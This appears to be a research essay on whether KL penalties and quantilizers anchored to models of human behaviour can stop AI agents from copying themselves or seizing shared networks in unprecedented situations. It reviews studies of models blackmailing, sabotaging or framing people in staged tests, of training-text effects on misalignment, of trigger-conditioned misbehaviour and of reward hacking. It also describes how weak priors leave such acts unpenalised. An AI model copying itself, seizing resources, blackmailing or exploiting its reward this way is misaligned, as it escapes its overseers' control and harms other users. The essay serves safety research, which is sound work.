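Some evidence suggests that training a language model to give good advice also changes how it acts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in staged situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average. They then trained it on conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of these conversations cut the rate to about 1%, which matched the effect of 85 million tokens of examples of the model itself resisting temptation. But the advice came from Claude, which rewrote its answers to fit principles set by Anthropic, and without the rewriting step the rate was 19%. The experiment therefore supports training on carefully written advice, but it doesn't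 show what a distribution of ordinary people's advice would do.

On the third reading, the nearest human act to self-copying might be hiring temporary staff. Many records show managers doing this when demand rises, so a model trained on them could be confident. But hiring is fairly safe for reasons that don't apply to copying. A new employee is a separate person who may notice a mistake, refuse an order or report it. Recruitment takes weeks, and someone has to approve the salary. Copies share every flaw of the original, start within seconds and can make more copies. Hiring records contain no examples of the resulting harm, so a low average hidden cost in those records is no evidence that copying is safe.

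Besides hiring, launching a copy resembles installing software on a second machine, which engineers do all the time, and releasing a self-spreading program, which they hardly ever do. The table uses invented but plausible probabilities to show how much the result depends on which comparison we choose. It assumes that copying scores highest on U.

| Reading | ρ(copy) | KL divergence if the agent always copies | Chance that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 copies |
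|---|---|---|---|
| A person literally in the AI's position | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Advice from people who run the service | 1% | 4.6 nats | 10% |
| Analogue: hiring temporary staff | 60% | 0.5 nats | 100% |
| Analogue: releasing a self-spreading program | 0.0001% | 13.8 nats | 0.001% |

Averaging the readings doesn't remove the problem. An equal mixture of the last three rows gives copying a probability of about 20%, so always copying takes 1.6 nats of KL divergence. The most permissive reading dominates because the mixture gives an act at least a third of the highest probability any of the three readings gives it, even if the other two give it almost none.

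### Running infrastructure at machine speed

Suppose the agent reroutes traffic on a shared network a thousand times a second. The literal reading fails again, since no person can make a thousand decisions in a second. People could advise the agent on general policy, but not on each move as it happens. They might tell it to stay within its allotted capacity and ask before touching anyone else's. That would rule out the worst plans but leave most individual moves open.

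The obvious analogue is an operator in a control room. Operators leave detailed logs and follow set procedures, so a model could predict their next move well. Suppose an operator makes 50 switches in a shift, and one switch in 10,000 cuts off another user by mistake. That is one accident in 200 shifts, which the designers might reasonably accept. An agent that copies the operator's choices exactly has zero KL divergence from ρ, but at a thousand switches a second it makes 3.6 million switches in an hour and causes about 360 accidents.

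The operator's log also leaves out the pauses between switches, which made those switches safe. During a pause, an operator can watch the effect of one switch before making the next, and a colleague can step in. At machine speed, the agent may have made tens of thousands of further moves by the time anyone reads the first alarm. Designers could include the time between moves in each action, and the model would then predict long pauses. But an agent that keeps to those pauses can't run the network at machine speed, which was the reason for using it.

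### A good predictor leaves little to choose from

Even after the designers choose a reading, they face a dilemma about how accurate the predictor should be. A very accurate predictor may put nearly all its probability on one action, which leaves a quantilizer almost nothing to select from. A less accurate one spreads its probability over other actions, but that spread reflects the learning algorithm more than the person.

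A quantilizer makes the second problem worse because it picks from the plans that score highest on U, even if the model gives them probability only by mistake. Suppose the model gives 99% to the plan an engineer would choose and 1% to plans the engineer would never choose, all of which score higher on U. As with the ten dangerous plans under the flat prior, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always picks from that 1%, so it never picks the engineer's plan.

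The best reply is that people often pass over a plan because it didn't occur to them, and only sometimes because they judged it bad. The variety in what a person might do is therefore real, and designers could recover it by asking a very good predictor what the person would do under slightly different conditions, such as with the options reordered, in a slightly warmer room, or after thinking of a few random words. The predictions would vary in ways that reflect the person. This can backfire when the changed condition bears on the decision. If the choice is whether to wear a jacket, changing the temperature makes the predicted choice worse.

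This seems a reasonable answer for ordinary work, where an engineer who sees the approved server pool listed first may well choose differently from one who sees it last. It helps much less with self-copying. The predictor needs a human situation to vary, and if self-copying is taken literally, there is none. If hiring is used as an analogue, the method produces a realistic range of hiring decisions, but none of them reflect the dangers of copying.

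### What networks predict far from their data

In practice, designers would train a neural network on whatever human behavior they had and query it in the new situation. How it behaves there depends a great deal on the type of model. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) studies agents that learn movement and hand-manipulation tasks with a KL penalty toward a model of expert behavior. The model predicts each action as a bell curve with a mean and a variance. In a task where a robotic hand opens a door, the neural network's variance was fairly small near the demonstrations but collapsed almost to zero away from them, so the network was most confident where it had no data.

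If the agent's bell curve has the same width σ as the model's and its mean differs by d, the KL divergence is

d² / (2σ²).

When σ is tiny, the penalty pulls the agent strongly toward the model's prediction, even where that prediction is poor. The gradient used to adjust the agent's behavior grows in proportion to 1/σ², which made training slow and unstable. Setting a minimum variance keeps the gradient from growing without limit, but Rudner and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for good learning, because the variance needs to increase with distance from the demonstrations. They replaced the network with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that bases its predictions on similarity to the recorded cases and becomes less certain as similarity falls. The new agents substantially outperformed the best earlier methods across a range of tasks.

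The same widening weakens a safety constraint. Suppose engineers normally claim about 20% of a shared network's capacity, and claiming 60% would cut off other users.

| Model of engineers in a new situation | σ, in percentage points | KL divergence for moving from 20% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| As certain as in familiar situations | 2 | 200 nats |
| Widened, like a Gaussian process | 20 | 2 nats |
| Collapsed, like the neural network | 0.2 | 20,000 nats |

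The widened model represents its uncertainty accurately, so the harmful move adds little KL divergence. That suited Rudner and colleagues because their reward was the true objective, as it was in Singh and colleagues' mazes. In the surge, however, U omits the harm to other users. The collapsed model is much safer in the table only because its mean happens to stay at 20%. If its mean has drifted to 60%, the agent claims 60% by default, and returning to a safe level requires 20,000 nats of KL divergence.

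In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that other networks' predictions usually drifted toward the *optimal constant solution* as inputs became less familiar. This is the best single answer that doesn't depend on the input. For a classifier, it is the overall frequency of each category in the training data. They trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches of objects. Some networks sorted inputs into categories, some estimated a number with a margin of error, and some could decline to answer.

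The researchers traced the drift to the network's later layers. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals there, so terms that don't depend on the input dominated the output. The pattern failed in some cases, including *adversarial inputs*, which someone has deliberately altered to mislead a network. Kang and colleagues say they can't yet specify when it will hold. In their number-estimating networks, the predicted variance grew as inputs became less familiar, whereas Rudner and colleagues saw it collapse. Kang and colleagues limit their hypothesis to inputs with many dimensions, such as images. That limit may explain part of the difference.

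If a model of engineers behaved this way, an unprecedented surge would make it predict the average mix of everything engineers do. That is much better than a flat prior. If engineers choose dangerous plans in one in a million incidents, those plans keep that probability, and choosing them every time still requires a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. But the average also ignores what is new about the situation. Engineers may often have taken every server in the approved pool without harm, but doing so may be disastrous in a surge where other services depend on that pool, and the model would still give it the usual probability. An average over recorded acts also can't provide a useful probability for self-copying, because the records contain no examples of it.

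Later work gives no reason to expect all networks to follow one rule. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, review a proof that a common type of network can become arbitrarily confident far from its data. They also tested models on a wave pattern generated by a mathematical law. A model that had recovered the law could answer 56.3% of the distant questions from the training data alone. On those questions, groups of separately trained networks were confidently wrong, while measures based on distance from the data rated the same questions as the most uncertain.

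The second failure matters for a Gaussian process or any other prior that widens with distance from recorded cases. Some human rules extend well beyond those cases. Nearly all engineers who have never seen ten million requests a second would still refuse to take over a hospital's servers. A prior that widens only because the traffic figure is unfamiliar loses this knowledge and gives the takeover too much probability.

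### Text about AI fills the gap

A language model's training text, unlike a log of engineers' actions, includes a great deal of writing about AI systems that copy themselves or seize control of networks. Much of this writing is fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites an analysis by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic*, which found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. A novelist may have an AI copy itself because that makes a good plot, and a safety researcher may describe the same act as a warning, but neither is recording how often it happens. The resulting prior needn't be flat, but it isn't a record of human behavior.

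In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence that this text matters. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. For one model, they removed most such text with a blocklist, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. For two others, they kept it and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs facing high-stakes choices. These documents showed good behavior for one model and bad behavior for the other. They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

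| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text made the models choose the misaligned option less often, so ordinary writing about AI seems to push the prior in a bad direction. The filter removed technical and factual discussion along with fiction, so it's unclear which of them was responsible. Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones. The synthetic documents changed the base models most when they came near the end of training, so the prior depends on the order of the training data as well as on how people behave.

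Tice and colleagues call what they measured an *alignment prior*, the distribution of aligned and misaligned behavior that a base model draws on when it acts as a given character. This is close to what ρ would be for an agent built on such a model. But the published rates don't show whether the prior is diffuse. A model that makes misaligned choices 45% of the time might be near even odds in most scenarios, or it might be firmly aligned in some and firmly misaligned in others. A KL penalty would work quite differently in the second case, because it would hold the agent to the misaligned choice wherever the model is firmly misaligned.

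Suppose for simplicity that each rate is the model's probability of choosing the misaligned option in every scenario. Always choosing that option then requires a KL divergence of 0.8 nats from the ordinary model and 2.4 nats from the best one. At λ = 0.1, a divergence of 2.4 nats incurs a penalty of only 0.24 units of U. Making one-fifth as many bad choices is a real improvement in the model's unprompted behavior, but it adds only 1.6 nats of protection against an optimizing agent. By comparison, the dangerous plans in the familiar surge required a divergence of 13.8 nats from the prior.

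The tests were also simple, with one question at a time and no tools. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once because of the expense, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs. The general effect has some independent support. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found that training on documents about AIs that exploit flaws in their reward made models exploit such flaws more or less often, depending on the documents' message. The results for filtering are less consistent. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a study of small models, found that removing harmful text in general made the models less safe. That filter had a different target, but the result suggests that a model may need to have read about bad behavior to avoid it.

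Kutasov and colleagues reached a similar explanation by studying the behavior of finished models. They think that when a situation falls outside a model's safety training, the model falls back on its pretraining prior. On this view, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the staged scenarios as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI character would. The model was more misaligned when the scenario gave the AI another name, which fits this view because safety training had associated good behavior with the name Claude. They then trained base models on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about admirable AIs before giving them ordinary chat training. In the largest version, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The result shows that new stories can change the prior. It is weaker evidence that old science fiction caused the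 original behavior, and they call it only the most likely source.

Asking for a human's plan doesn't reliably keep this material out. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests a prompt that introduces the writer as a good person who wants to accomplish the task, but the model might then portray someone who merely believes they are good. A quantilizer that selects hard for unlikely, high-scoring answers might portray a deceptive AI pretending to be a good and very capable human.

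### Which humans the model draws on

Text about people also shapes the prior for AI behavior. *Story Imprinting*, a September 2026 study, tested this with stories that contained no AIs. One experiment trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations.

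The model's assistant picked up habits from some characters more than others. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%. The pattern largely held in a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, when example dialogues set up a helpful or a dismissive character. In another experiment, the assistant picked up habits from characters with links to elite universities 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for otherwise identical characters at less prestigious ones.

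In effect, the model itself selects the nearest human analogue, seemingly by manner and social type. An agent running a network may therefore draw more on a polite, well-educated adviser in a story than on a control-room operator, even though the operator's caution is more relevant.

In the insult experiment, a real network learned to behave normally until some event and then change. The Bayesian imitator has a weakness for programs of this form, and the network learned its rule from only 100 short stories. Edward James Young describes a similar result with another language model, Nemotron 120B. Researchers trained it on documents about AIs that are misaligned only in a mode marked by a special new token, and its misalignment was then selective in the same way. In both cases the training text described the trigger, so neither experiment shows that a network would invent such an exception.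 But fiction about AI contains many machines that serve faithfully until they gain enough power, and a model can learn that pattern even if no human has ever behaved that way.

### Missing measurements

It is unclear how far these effects extend to realistic work. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used Tice and colleagues' documents to train models the size of o4-mini, with about 340 million tokens of either good or bad examples. On the two-option questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On realistic conversations and tasks with tools, the models trained on good and bad examples did not differ consistently, and on one benchmark the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs did better. OpenAI ran these tests after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, so they don't show what the base model would have predicted.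 The documents may never have changed its predictions about such tasks, or later training may have hidden the change.

Most other tests of agents have the same limitation. Kutasov and colleagues measured blackmail after chat training. In simulations from summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) looked for harmful behavior in agents built on more than a dozen models from six developers, but these were finished models. *Announcing Geodesic Research*, from the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, describes plans to train large open base models on similar documents and then train them with reinforcement learning on agentic tasks. That should show how long the effect lasts. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises the more speculative worry that a model aware enough of its situation might come to distrust developers who had filled its training data with flattering stories about AI.

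A KL constraint depends on the total probability a base model gives to launching a copy of itself, or to seizing a shared network, in the middle of a realistic task, but none of these experiments reports that number. To measure it, researchers would have to give a base model the record of an agent's work up to that point and add up the probability of every command that would carry out the act. They could then check whether the total changes when the record describes the agent as a person, as an AI, or as an AI with a particular name, and whether the model's probability is spread evenly over the alternatives or concentrated on one. The question may soon be practical. Experiments that Anthropic describes alongside *Teaching Claude why*, its public summary of the work by Kutasov and colleagues, suggest that small models may be only months from being able to copy themselves onto devices such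 as smart ovens and Android TVs.

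## Where trained language models depart from their base models

If quantilizers and KL penalties constrain an agent less where human behavior gives no clear guide, training should move a language model furthest from its base model where the base model is unsure. Some evidence comes from several groups that have compared trained models with their base models token by token. Most of this evidence is from mathematics problems, and many of the training runs had no KL penalty. Those runs can show only where reward alone pushes a model, so they aren't evidence of a penalty failing.

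### The teacher that stopped talking

In the experiment closest to the theory, from 2024, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an open language model, to write a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained an agent to take over the teacher's lines. A smaller model scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. A conversation lasted 256 tokens. The base distribution ρ was Mixtral's prediction of the teacher's next token, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats, which it could use in any way.

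With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, so two empty replies earn as much as the warmest possible reply and use far fewer tokens. Once the teacher's lines are blank, Mixtral tends to leave the student's lines blank too. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it still used almost the whole budget to make silence more common.

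Both agents used much of their KL budget in the first few replies, because Mixtral gives blank replies a low probability only at the start. It predicts each line from the earlier ones, so after a few blank turns it gives further blanks a high probability. The Bayesian imitator in Cohen and colleagues' theorem similarly comes to assign a high probability to whatever the agent has started doing.

The researchers trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others, so the 10-nat results describe only the runs in which optimization worked. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared pairs of transcripts:

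| Comparison | Which teacher was better | Which was more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

More optimization made the teacher worse and simpler. The margins of error are about 2 to 5 percentage points, so the ranking is clear.

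Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on 512-token conversations with the same total KL budgets. Although this halved the average divergence per token, blank replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Switching to silence uses up KL budget only once, and in a longer conversation more of the conversation remains after the switch. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total KL divergence, not the average per token.

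These results support much of the argument behind the theorem. Mixtral gave some probability to behavior that real teachers hardly ever show, the agent exploited it, and the behavior it settled on, silence, was simple. But the theorem also depends on policies with nearly maximal reward being simple *because* "maximize the reward" is a short instruction. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this, since silence is simple whether or not it earns the most reward. The experiment also doesn't test an unprecedented event, because a teacher-student conversation is ordinary and the agent made it strange by its own choices.

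The claim about real teachers is also partly a guess. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps saying nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". They are probably right about real conversations, but Mixtral's training text may include worksheets with blank lines of dialogue for pupils to fill in. If so, Mixtral may have predicted that text quite well, and the mistake would be to treat the text as a record of how teachers behave.

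### How common the penalty still is

In the same paper, Cohen and colleagues described all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents with KL regularization toward a predictive base model. It is no longer safe to assume this of every such model, although the penalty is still typical in RLHF, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Practice varies more when a program checks the answers. GRPO, a popular method for this kind of training, scores each answer against other answers to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it with a KL term in the loss. Some recent work keeps that term with a small coefficient. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) uses 0.001, as does *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which trains a model to classify unsafe requests. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model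 for research on catalysts, includes a penalty partly to prevent what it calls "exploitative outputs". *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adjusts the penalty's strength by subject and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

Other developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples. Ackermann and colleagues warn that when the reward comes from a learned model or from a language model acting as judge, omitting the penalty risks *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits errors in its reward.

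A coefficient of 0.001 may not constrain much anyway. Moving all the probability onto the ten dangerous plans in the familiar surge produces a divergence of 13.8 nats. If the coefficient acts as λ, the penalty for this is less than 0.014 units of U, while the gain is a full unit. To make those plans unattractive, ρ would have to give them a total probability below about 10⁻⁴³⁴. GRPO also divides rewards by their spread, which weakens the penalty further when rewards are between 0 and 1. These figures describe the optimal policy, and real training stops well short of it. A trained model may therefore stay close to its base model because training was short and each update was small, with the penalty contributing very little.

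### Which tokens change

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the best-known evidence that training changes a model's predictions mainly where they are uncertain. They had Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and measured the entropy of its prediction at each of more than a million tokens. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672. Entropy was lowest inside words, formulas and pieces of code, and highest at words like "however", "suppose" and "wait", where the reasoning could change direction.

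The researchers then trained the Qwen3-14B base model on mathematics problems with DAPO and no KL penalty. By the end of training, about 87% of the positions in the top fifth for entropy had also been in the top fifth in the base model. Entropy changed most where it had started high and changed little elsewhere.

In another test, they let only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy influence training. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems improved compared with training on every token:

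| Base model | Trained on all tokens | Trained on the most uncertain fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.6% | 56.7% |

Qwen3-8B did much worse when trained only on the four-fifths of tokens where it was least uncertain. So most of the useful learning seems to happen at uncertain tokens, at least in mathematics.

But a change in entropy doesn't fully measure how far a model has moved. Suppose the base model gives one token 99% and another 1%, and training swaps those probabilities. The entropy stays the same, yet the KL divergence is 4.5 nats. Wang and colleagues could miss a reversal like this where the base model is confident.

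*Sparse but Critical* compares the probabilities themselves, using a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that can't exceed log 2. It mainly studies two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B, one using DAPO without a KL penalty and the other using SimpleRL, whose objective includes a KL penalty according to *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025). The table gives results on the 2024 AIME problems. Its two rows about new top choices cover only the positions where the probabilities changed substantially.

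| | DAPO | SimpleRL |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | No | Yes |
| Positions with almost no change | Over 83% | Over 98% |
| New top choice was among the base model's top three | Over 80% | Over 90% |
| New top choice had under 1% in the base model | About 5% | Almost none |
| Accuracy (base model: 8.2%) | 44.8% | 25.5% |

DAPO made large changes at confident tokens as well as uncertain ones, which contradicts the simplest reading of Wang and colleagues' result. SimpleRL's large changes were mostly at uncertain tokens. The two recipes differed in training data and clipping as well as in the KL penalty, so the penalty may not explain this difference.

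Clipping limits how much a single round of training can gain by making a token more likely. With an upper setting of 0.2, training has no incentive to raise a token's probability further once it has risen by 20% since the last round. DAPO normally uses 0.28. If clipping were an exact limit, raising a token's probability from 1% to 50% would take about 22 rounds at 0.2 and 16 at 0.28. A token already at 90% is barely affected, because its probability can't rise by more than about 11% anyway. Clipping therefore matters most for the unlikely tokens that training must promote to overturn a confident prediction. Unlike a KL penalty, clipping measures change from the model's last version, so changes can add up over many rounds.

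*Sparse but Critical* reports a more controlled comparison that separates the effect of clipping from that of the KL penalty. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO twice on the same data, without a KL penalty, and changed only the clipping setting. Looser clipping produced more large changes at tokens where the base model was confident, while tighter clipping kept large changes mostly to tokens where it was unsure. Clipping alone can therefore produce the pattern that seemed to come from a penalty.

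Even without clipping, ordinary training favors uncertain positions. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a short proof of why. When the model samples a token and training adjusts its output scores, the size of the adjustment is proportional to

1 − π(token).

With the same reward signal, a token that had a 20% chance gets 80 times the adjustment of one that had a 99% chance. A confident model nearly always samples the likely token, so it receives few strong adjustments at that position. The proof is for DAPO, which has no KL penalty, so training would move models most where they are unsure even without a penalty. Finding that pattern in a trained model is therefore not evidence that a penalty failed there.

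The same paper confirms that entropy misses some of the important changes. The researchers generated answers with a base model and replaced selected tokens with the trained model's choices. They could match the trained model's accuracy by replacing about 10% of tokens if they chose them by how much training had lowered each token's log probability. Choosing by divergence took more replacements, and choosing by entropy took more again. (All three of these token-level studies come from Alibaba and rely largely on its own models, although *Sparse but Critical* also reports sparse changes in a model from Mistral.)

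Changing a few tokens can greatly change a model's accuracy. *Sparse but Critical* reports that taking an average of 38 tokens per answer from the SimpleRL model, under 4% of the total, raised the base model's accuracy on the 2024 problems from 8% to over 25%. Taking 29 tokens per answer from the base model lowered the trained model's accuracy to about 8%. A model can therefore have a low average divergence per token and still produce very different results, as with the silent teacher.

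None of these studies trained the same model on the same data with and without a KL penalty and compared where the results differed from the base model. That experiment would show much more directly whether the penalty confines changes to tokens where the base model is uncertain, and whether it still limits changes there.

### Relaxing the penalty on uncertain tokens

The addition experiment by Vassoyan and colleagues comes closer, because both of its main runs used a KL penalty. One run used the standard penalty, and the other reduced it where the base model was unsure. Before reinforcement learning, the 85-million-parameter model solved 48.8% of sums in which both numbers had eight digits, one digit more than in its earlier training. It solved 69.0% of sums in which one of the numbers could be shorter. Its certainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, was on average 0.13 lower at the tokens where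 it had to handle the extra digit than elsewhere.

The model then trained with reinforcement learning, receiving a reward of 1 for a correct sum and 0 otherwise. The penalty coefficient was 5, which is strict for a reward that can't exceed 1. Under the standard penalty, the probability of the right token at these critical points often fell back toward its starting level. Under the reduced penalty, it rose and stayed high, and the model learned eight-digit sums significantly better.

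So the standard penalty still constrained the model at the uncertain tokens, strongly enough to suppress a correct answer. This is evidence against the claim that a KL penalty automatically fails where the base model is unsure. It also agrees with the mathematics of a flat prior, under which a large enough λ still keeps the agent from concentrating its choices.

In the main run, the modified penalty multiplied the standard one by the base model's certainty raised to the power of 150. Even a modest drop in certainty therefore removes almost all of the constraint. If certainty is close to 1 at most tokens and 0.13 lower at a critical one, the penalty there falls to less than a billionth of its normal strength. In further tests, powers from 10 to 500 did slightly better than the standard penalty, though with wide margins of error, and a power of 10,000 did very badly. Vassoyan and colleagues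 caution that they tested only a small model on a simple task.

### Uncertain tokens and unprecedented acts

All of this evidence concerns uncertainty about the next token, and entropy doesn't distinguish real variety in what people write from a lack of evidence about it. Vassoyan and colleagues note that their measure of certainty covers only variation in the data and omits uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge, which a Bayesian method would include. Their measure also can't detect when a model is confidently wrong.

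The highest-entropy words in Wang and colleagues' study illustrate the difference. Qwen may give both "however" and "suppose" substantial probability as the next word in a proof, but mathematicians have often written both, and choosing one over the other probably does no harm.

The opposite case is more worrying. Suppose the agent running the online service starts typing a command that copies its own files to another server. Engineers copy files every day, so most of the command follows a familiar format. The base model may be unsure about the first one or two tokens and almost certain about the rest. Its average entropy over the whole command would then be low, making the action look routine. The silent teacher was a milder version of this, because Mixtral became confident in a pattern that hardly any real teacher follows.

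Reinforcement learning rarely promotes very unlikely tokens, but this is also less reassuring than it sounds, because plausible tokens can add up to a very rare act, just as ten routine steps can together launch a copy of the agent. A token with a 20% chance would not count as unlikely in *Sparse but Critical*, yet the base model would produce a given sequence of ten such tokens only about once in ten million attempts.

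Of the tasks in these studies, the eight-digit sums come closest to a situation that was new to the base model. The base model was less certain at a few critical tokens because it lacked precedent. But the reward for a correct sum covered everything that mattered, so the researchers wanted the trained model to depart from the base model at those tokens. In the unprecedented surge, the same freedom to depart from the base model would extend to the dangerous plans.

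## Ways to keep a constraint where the prior is uninformative

An agent that keeps several models of the same people can often distinguish real variety in their choices from a lack of evidence about them, which it can't do from entropy alone. All the good models predict a similar spread if the choices really vary, but the models tend to disagree if evidence is lacking.

### Taking the lowest probability

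Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use this disagreement to build a *pessimistic imitator*. Like an ordinary Bayesian imitator, it weighs many models of the human, but instead of averaging their predictions, it gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. With the leftover probability, it asks the human to choose. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models with at least as much weight, including itself.

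Suppose three models of the engineers remain when an unprecedented surge in traffic arrives. Models A and B describe people who keep to ordinary plans. Model C describes people who behave normally until traffic passes ten million requests a second and then usually launch copies of the agent. With α = 0.05, all three are plausible.

| | Weight | Add servers | Drop requests | Launch copies | Ask for help |
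|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Model B | 0.3 | 50% | 50% | 0% | |
| Model C | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 80% | |
| Ordinary Bayesian average | | 58% | 34% | 8% | 0% |
| Pessimistic imitator | | 10% | 10% | 0% | 80% |

An agent anchored to the average can launch copies every time with a KL divergence of only 2.5 nats. Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2024 using the pessimistic imitator as the base policy, which makes the divergence infinite if the agent launches copies even occasionally.

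The proof that this works takes one line. Let τ be the trusted policy and ν the pessimistic imitator. If τ is among the plausible models, then ν(a) ≤ τ(a) for every action, so log(π(a)/ν(a)) ≥ log(π(a)/τ(a)), and averaging over the agent's choices gives

KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖τ).

If an imitator's probability for each action, ν(a), is never higher than the actual people's probability, τ(a), then a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the people. Closeness to an ordinary Bayesian imitator can't ensure this. The same inequality would protect a quantilizer, because an action with probability at most ν(a)/q also has probability at most τ(a)/q.

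The inequality can be very loose, though. If model A is correct, an agent that splits its choices evenly between the two ordinary plans is 0.09 nats from the engineers but 1.61 nats from the pessimistic imitator. No policy that always acts can get closer to the imitator, because the imitator's probabilities for the three actions total 20%, and −log 0.2 is 1.61. A budget of 10 nats would cover only six decisions like this one. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act, and recommend that it then ask a human if one is available.

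### How often the agent asks

Requests for help become rarer over time. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, N is the number of possible actions, and w is the prior weight of the true model, then Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

expected value of Σ θₜ³ ≤ N · (24/w + 12) / α³.

A finite sum of cubes doesn't limit the total number of requests. An agent that asks with probability 1/√t at step t has a finite sum, yet it asks about 2,000 times in the first million steps and never stops completely. The bound on the sum is also about 5 × 10¹⁵ with two actions, w = 1% and α = 0.0001, so an agent could ask at every step for longer than any real system will run.

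A toy example went much better. The imitator stood in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and it began with about half a million models of the travel agent's choices. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. But the clients were the same three throughout, so the imitator never entered a new domain.

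In a new domain, the agent may refuse to act without asking a human. If model C gave copying a probability of 100% instead of 80%, every action's lowest probability across the models would be zero, and the agent would always ask. One human answer can rule out model C, but not a similar model whose exception starts a step later, because its predictions don't differ until then.

Designers can't easily exclude such models by raising α. The true model stays plausible throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight, so a 99% guarantee requires α to be at most 1% of w. If the true model takes 100 bits to write down, w is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ and α must be at most about 8 × 10⁻³³. After plenty of data, the true model might hold half the weight. A version of it with a 30-bit exception for the new event would then hold about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, far above the threshold this α sets. The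 choice of α in effect determines how strange an exception the system guards against. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest starting with a long run of human demonstrations, which usually raises the true model's weight and allows a larger α. But those demonstrations can't show whether the people themselves would behave differently after the event.

The guarantee also assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers from the start, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic. Humans could never copy themselves, so their answers about self-copying are advice, and the agent imitates an adviser rather than someone performing the act. An agent that reroutes traffic a thousand times a second would need ten human answers a second even if it asked only 1% of the time.

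Other work suggests that some dependence on a human is unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm either keeps asking its mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough that an agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that asks when its situation is unlike any it has seen. The agent's rate of asking falls to zero and its average reward approaches the mentor's, even if some errors are permanent and no situation ever repeats exactly.

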